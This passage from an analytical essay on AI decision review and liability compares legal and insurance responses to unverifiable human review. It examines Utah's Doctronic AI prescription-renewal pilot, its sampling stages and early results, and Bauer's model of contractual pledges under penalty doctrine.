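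Appeals matter more, because a reviewer can hear facts that the software never received. But an appeal doesn't require an approval click beforehand. If the benefits office spends two minutes reviewing each of its 10,000 outputs, the same working time would cover 1,000 appeals of 20 minutes each. Many people never appeal, though. The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that only about 0.2% of those refused care appealed. An office that relied on appeals would miss most of its errors unless it also looked for them itself.

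John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability". A doctor should answer for a case they had time to judge, but a signature given without that time makes the wrong person answerable. Kasneci and Kasneci would instead have organisations name someone responsible for the safety of the whole deployed system, who can at least change the staffing or switch off the software.

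The reply is a good reason to keep a way to reach a human decision-maker, but not to treat an unproven approval step as a safeguard.

### Four possible responses

Courts, lawmakers and insurers could respond to unverifiable review in four main ways, and could combine them.

| Response | Incentives | People harmed by errors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give no legal or insurance credit for unproven review | Organisations have a reason to test and record their reviews | Can more easily show carelessness, but may still have to show that it caused the harm | Testing and record-keeping, which weigh most on small firms |
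| Hold deployers or developers liable regardless of review | Organisations have a reason to reduce errors by any means | Need not prove anything about the review | Careful organisations also pay, and premiums rise |
| Limit AI decisions to the number that people can properly review | Organisations have a reason to hire reviewers or use AI less | Suffer fewer AI errors, but may wait longer | Reviewers' time |
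| Test, sample and insure the system instead of reviewing each case | Developers have a reason to do well on the tests | Depend on the insurance and on their right to sue | Testing, monitoring and premiums |

**No credit for unproven review.** A court or insurer would treat an organisation that cannot prove its review as though it had done none. This would reverse the earlier result on thin records, in which a firm with 80% careful reviews lost an average of about $571,000 per claim with detailed records and $500,000 with thin ones. If courts treated a missing record like proof of nominal review, the average loss with thin records would rise to $900,000, and the firm would be better off keeping detailed ones.

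Insurers could do the same with premiums. The careful firm in the earlier example would save $87,500 a year by proving its quality if insurers otherwise charged it a single rate set for careful and careless firms together. It would save $175,000 if they charged every unproven firm the careless firm's rate. A single insurer would struggle to keep charging that rate, however, because a rival could offer careful but unproven firms a lower one.

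Much depends on what counts as proof of review. If a name and a timestamp are enough, organisations will improve their logging software without improving their review. A stricter standard, such as the share of deliberately planted errors that a reviewer catches, avoids this problem but is hard on a radiologist who reviewed carefully and whose hospital recorded only "agree".

**Liability regardless of review.** If the deployer pays for every harmful error, the injured person must still show that the output was wrong and harmed them, but not what the reviewer did. The deployer can then decide whether review is worth the money. In the earlier example, careful review costs $120,000 a year and prevents $175,000 in claims, so the firm would pay for it. If a better AI system cut the error rate from 1% to 0.2%, careful review would prevent only $35,000 in claims, and the firm could sensibly drop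 it without pretending that it still reviewed outputs carefully.

This works only if injured people make claims. If half of them never discovered the error, careful review would save the firm $87,500 instead of $175,000, and the firm would abandon it even though the harm to the public had not changed. Biased hiring recommendations and wrongly refused benefits often go unnoticed. The developer controls the AI's error rate and the deployer controls the review, so making only one of them liable weakens the other's reason to take care. Making both liable leads to disputes over who owes what, in which the review records become evidence again.

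One option is to limit how many cases each reviewer handles, since outsiders can count cases and staff even though they can't see how carefully each case is reviewed. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions, along with thresholds at which an organisation must stop or roll back a system. Such limits can require a lot of staff time. At five minutes a claim, the 300,000 refusals that Cigna's doctors reportedly signed in about 100 hours would take 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for eight weeks. Cigna says the step only matches codes. If so, five minutes would be a waste, so any limit has to depend on the type of decision.

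Extra time may not be enough to keep reviewers competent. In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer models a reviewer who learns only from the AI's failures and forgets between them. As the AI improves, failures become rarer, so people must handle a larger share of cases themselves to maintain their skill. In his illustrative examples, that share is 75% in software development, where he assumes the AI fails 30% of the time, and 92% in radiology, where he assumes it fails 10% of the time. If the pattern is right, the volume limit becomes most burdensome when the AI is most useful.

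Kasneci and Kasneci would match the safeguard to the risk. For AI agents, they would automate low-risk actions, require a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and add an independent check for high-risk ones. This leaves open how to supervise the automated actions.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is trying to replace case-by-case review of repeat prescriptions with testing and sampling. A 2024 state law lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waive rules temporarily so that companies can try out AI under supervision. In January 2026 the state launched a pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company whose chatbot renews prescriptions. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled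 that it did not plan to intervene.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software looks for a more recent prescription in a national database, asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests, and then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point.

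Doctronic's main argument for the pilot is that it would improve access to care. Doctronic states in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and that patients who can't get a prescription renewed stop taking their medicine. A strict volume limit would not help those patients.

Physician review shrinks in three stages:

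| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement sets the first-stage threshold at 250 patients in all, although Medical Economics (2026) reported a stricter threshold of 250 decisions in each class of drug. The difference matters because the agreement covers drugs as varied as vitamin D, the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. A problem with one of these could easily fail to appear among 250 patients.

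Even for the system as a whole, 250 patients is a small test. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. Finding none among all 1,250 patients in the first two stages would lower that limit to about 0.24%. Both limits hold only if the physicians catch every dangerous renewal. If they catch half, the limits double. The test of the AI therefore depends on how well physicians do the same kind of review that the pilot is meant to replace.

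Sampling in the last stage would reveal common faults much better than rare ones. Suppose the software approves 10,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A 5% sample would have about a 40% chance of including any of the ten dangerous renewals.

### Reporting, liability and insurance

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report on how many requests its software approved and refused, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed with the software. The report must also include complaints, any harm to patients that Doctronic learns of, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. Most deployers tell regulators far less about their reviewers, though a company may never hear about a patient who has a bad reaction and goes to an emergency department. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

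The agreement leaves an injured patient's legal remedies intact, and Doctronic must protect the state agencies involved from any resulting claims. It also partly addresses the moral crumple zone, because the state's licensing division will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised, if the clinician had no direct contact with the patient. That promise binds only the licensing division, so it would not stop a patient from suing the clinician. *Healthcare AI*, a later set of slides from the State of Utah for its medical board, says that the pilot's terms and conditions had changed to clarify liability.

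The agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate financial resources but sets no minimum amount of insurance. The company says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. How much that policy would help a patient depends on its limit and exclusions, and on whether cover continues once physicians stop approving each renewal. Medical Protection, for example, does not help its members with claims over fully autonomous AI. If Utah wants insurance to partly replace human review, it would make sense for the agreement to specify the cover required.

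### Critics and early results

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had consulted it and argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment. Without one, it warned, patients could stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. Such harm builds up slowly and may never appear in an incident report.

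The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials answered that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the pilot was safe because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. This was a reasonable answer in April, but the pilot is designed to remove that safeguard, and the answer would not address the board's objection once the software began issuing prescriptions before a physician reviewed them.

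The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported a suspension and asked for physician oversight that is "substantive, not symbolic". It objected that clinicians remain liable while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, also urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

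In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The software referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

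So out of 1,000 requests, the software would have renewed about 65 prescriptions for which the physician wanted more information first. Most of these may have been harmless. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, Doctronic analyzed the disagreements reported by then and rated their risk as minor to moderate at most. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. An outside security test found that the system was potentially vulnerable to deliberate misuse, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

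The 91% measures agreement, and it has the same weakness as a low override rate. The physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so they could not easily notice a question it had failed to ask. They also worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small. According to the state's slides, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a fair benchmark for ordinary practice, but it cannot reveal errors the clinicians and the AI share. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could help most by giving the physicians some renewals known to be unsafe.

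Doctronic's agreement lists rates to measure but sets no pass marks. Utah did set them for its next pilot, in which a company called Legion Health renews some psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with Legion's software in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short, although the two pilots cover different drugs and may count disagreements differently. A pass mark fixed in advance is harder to reinterpret later, but it also gives reviewers paid by the company a reason to agree with the software.

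The Doctronic pilot was still in its first stage, with a physician approving every renewal, when Fierce Healthcare reported its five-month results. Those results therefore show how the AI and the physicians worked together, not whether sampling and insurance can replace the physicians, even though press reports often describe the pilot as renewing prescriptions without a doctor. The programme is also growing. The state's slides mention about 40 new proposals, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four pilots by October, with the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health signed on. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor and member of Utah's advisory group for AI in healthcare, considers most of the roughly 190 drugs in Doctronic's pilot low-risk but warns of this kind of "scope creep".

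### Pledges larger than the loss

A client with a contract can also ask for the kind of pledge described earlier, a fixed payment if an AI error gets past the firm's staff. The client then has to prove only that the work failed, not how anyone reviewed it.

The pledge has to exceed the loss because some failures can't be proved. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer works out by how much. The pledge can separate skilled firms from unskilled ones only if

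m ≥ 1 / (θ(1 − ξκ)).

- **m** is the enforceable multiple, the largest pledge that courts will enforce, divided by the client's actual loss.
- **θ** is the basic chance that the client can establish a failure when one has occurred.
- **ξ** measures how far the tool that checks the work relies on the same underlying AI model as the tool that produced it.
- **κ** is the share of AI errors that such tools have in common. Bauer uses the limit that this share approaches.

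The last two matter because a client may check an AI-written report with another AI. If both tools are built on the same model, the second may miss the first one's mistake. If θ is 0.6 and ξκ is 0.2, the client can prove 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of failures, so the multiple must be at least 1/0.48, or about 2.1. The firm would have to pledge about $2.08 million for the client to recover a $1 million loss on average. With a fully independent checking tool, ξ would be zero and the multiple would fall to about 1.7.

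Courts may refuse to enforce such a sum because of the penalty doctrine, the rule against contract terms that punish a breach instead of protecting the other side. Bauer puts the enforceable multiple in the United States at 1, so a pledge of 2.1 times the loss would fail there. English law has been more flexible since the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Cavendish v Makdessi* and *ParkingEye v Beavis*. English courts weigh the payment against the other side's legitimate interest, which can go beyond financial loss. In *ParkingEye*, that interest was running a parking scheme.

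Bauer suggests that a client might have a similar interest in the firm keeping its reviewers skilled enough to catch the AI's errors, but he knows of no court that has accepted this under the *Cavendish* test. His central figure of 3 for the United Kingdom relies partly on litigation in which the courts upheld a default interest rate four times the normal one. He considers anything from 1.2 to 4 defensible. The example's 2.1 is within that range, so it is uncertain whether an English court would enforce the pledge.

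The firm must also be able to pay its pledge. In Bauer's figures for British radiology, the law would allow a large enough pledge, but the firm's available capital would cover only about 93% of the client's loss on average. Across five occupations in the United Kingdom and the United States, he finds that pledges meet all the conditions only in British software development and British auditing.

Insurance exclusions could make this worse. In Bauer's model, a court recognises the client's interest only if pledges in the market distinguish skilled firms from unskilled ones. If insurers withdraw and firms can no longer back large pledges, that evidence disappears and courts go back to enforcing only the actual loss. They may continue to do so for a very long time after insurance returns. Bauer had a computer check the proof's core logic, so the doubt is about the assumptions. He chose the model's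 parameters instead of estimating them, and the model describes how courts might abandon a position that no court is known to have taken.

The doctrine applies to payments triggered by a breach, so firms could try to avoid it by, for example, making part of their fee depend on the result. They could also make failures easier to prove, with better logs, agreed acceptance criteria and audit trails. If these raised θ from 0.6 to 0.9 in the example, the required multiple would fall from 2.1 to about 1.4. That would still be too high for an American court, but a client there with a pledge equal to its loss would recover 72% of the loss on average instead of 48%. None of this helps a patient or a rejected loan applicant who has no contract in which to demand a pledge.
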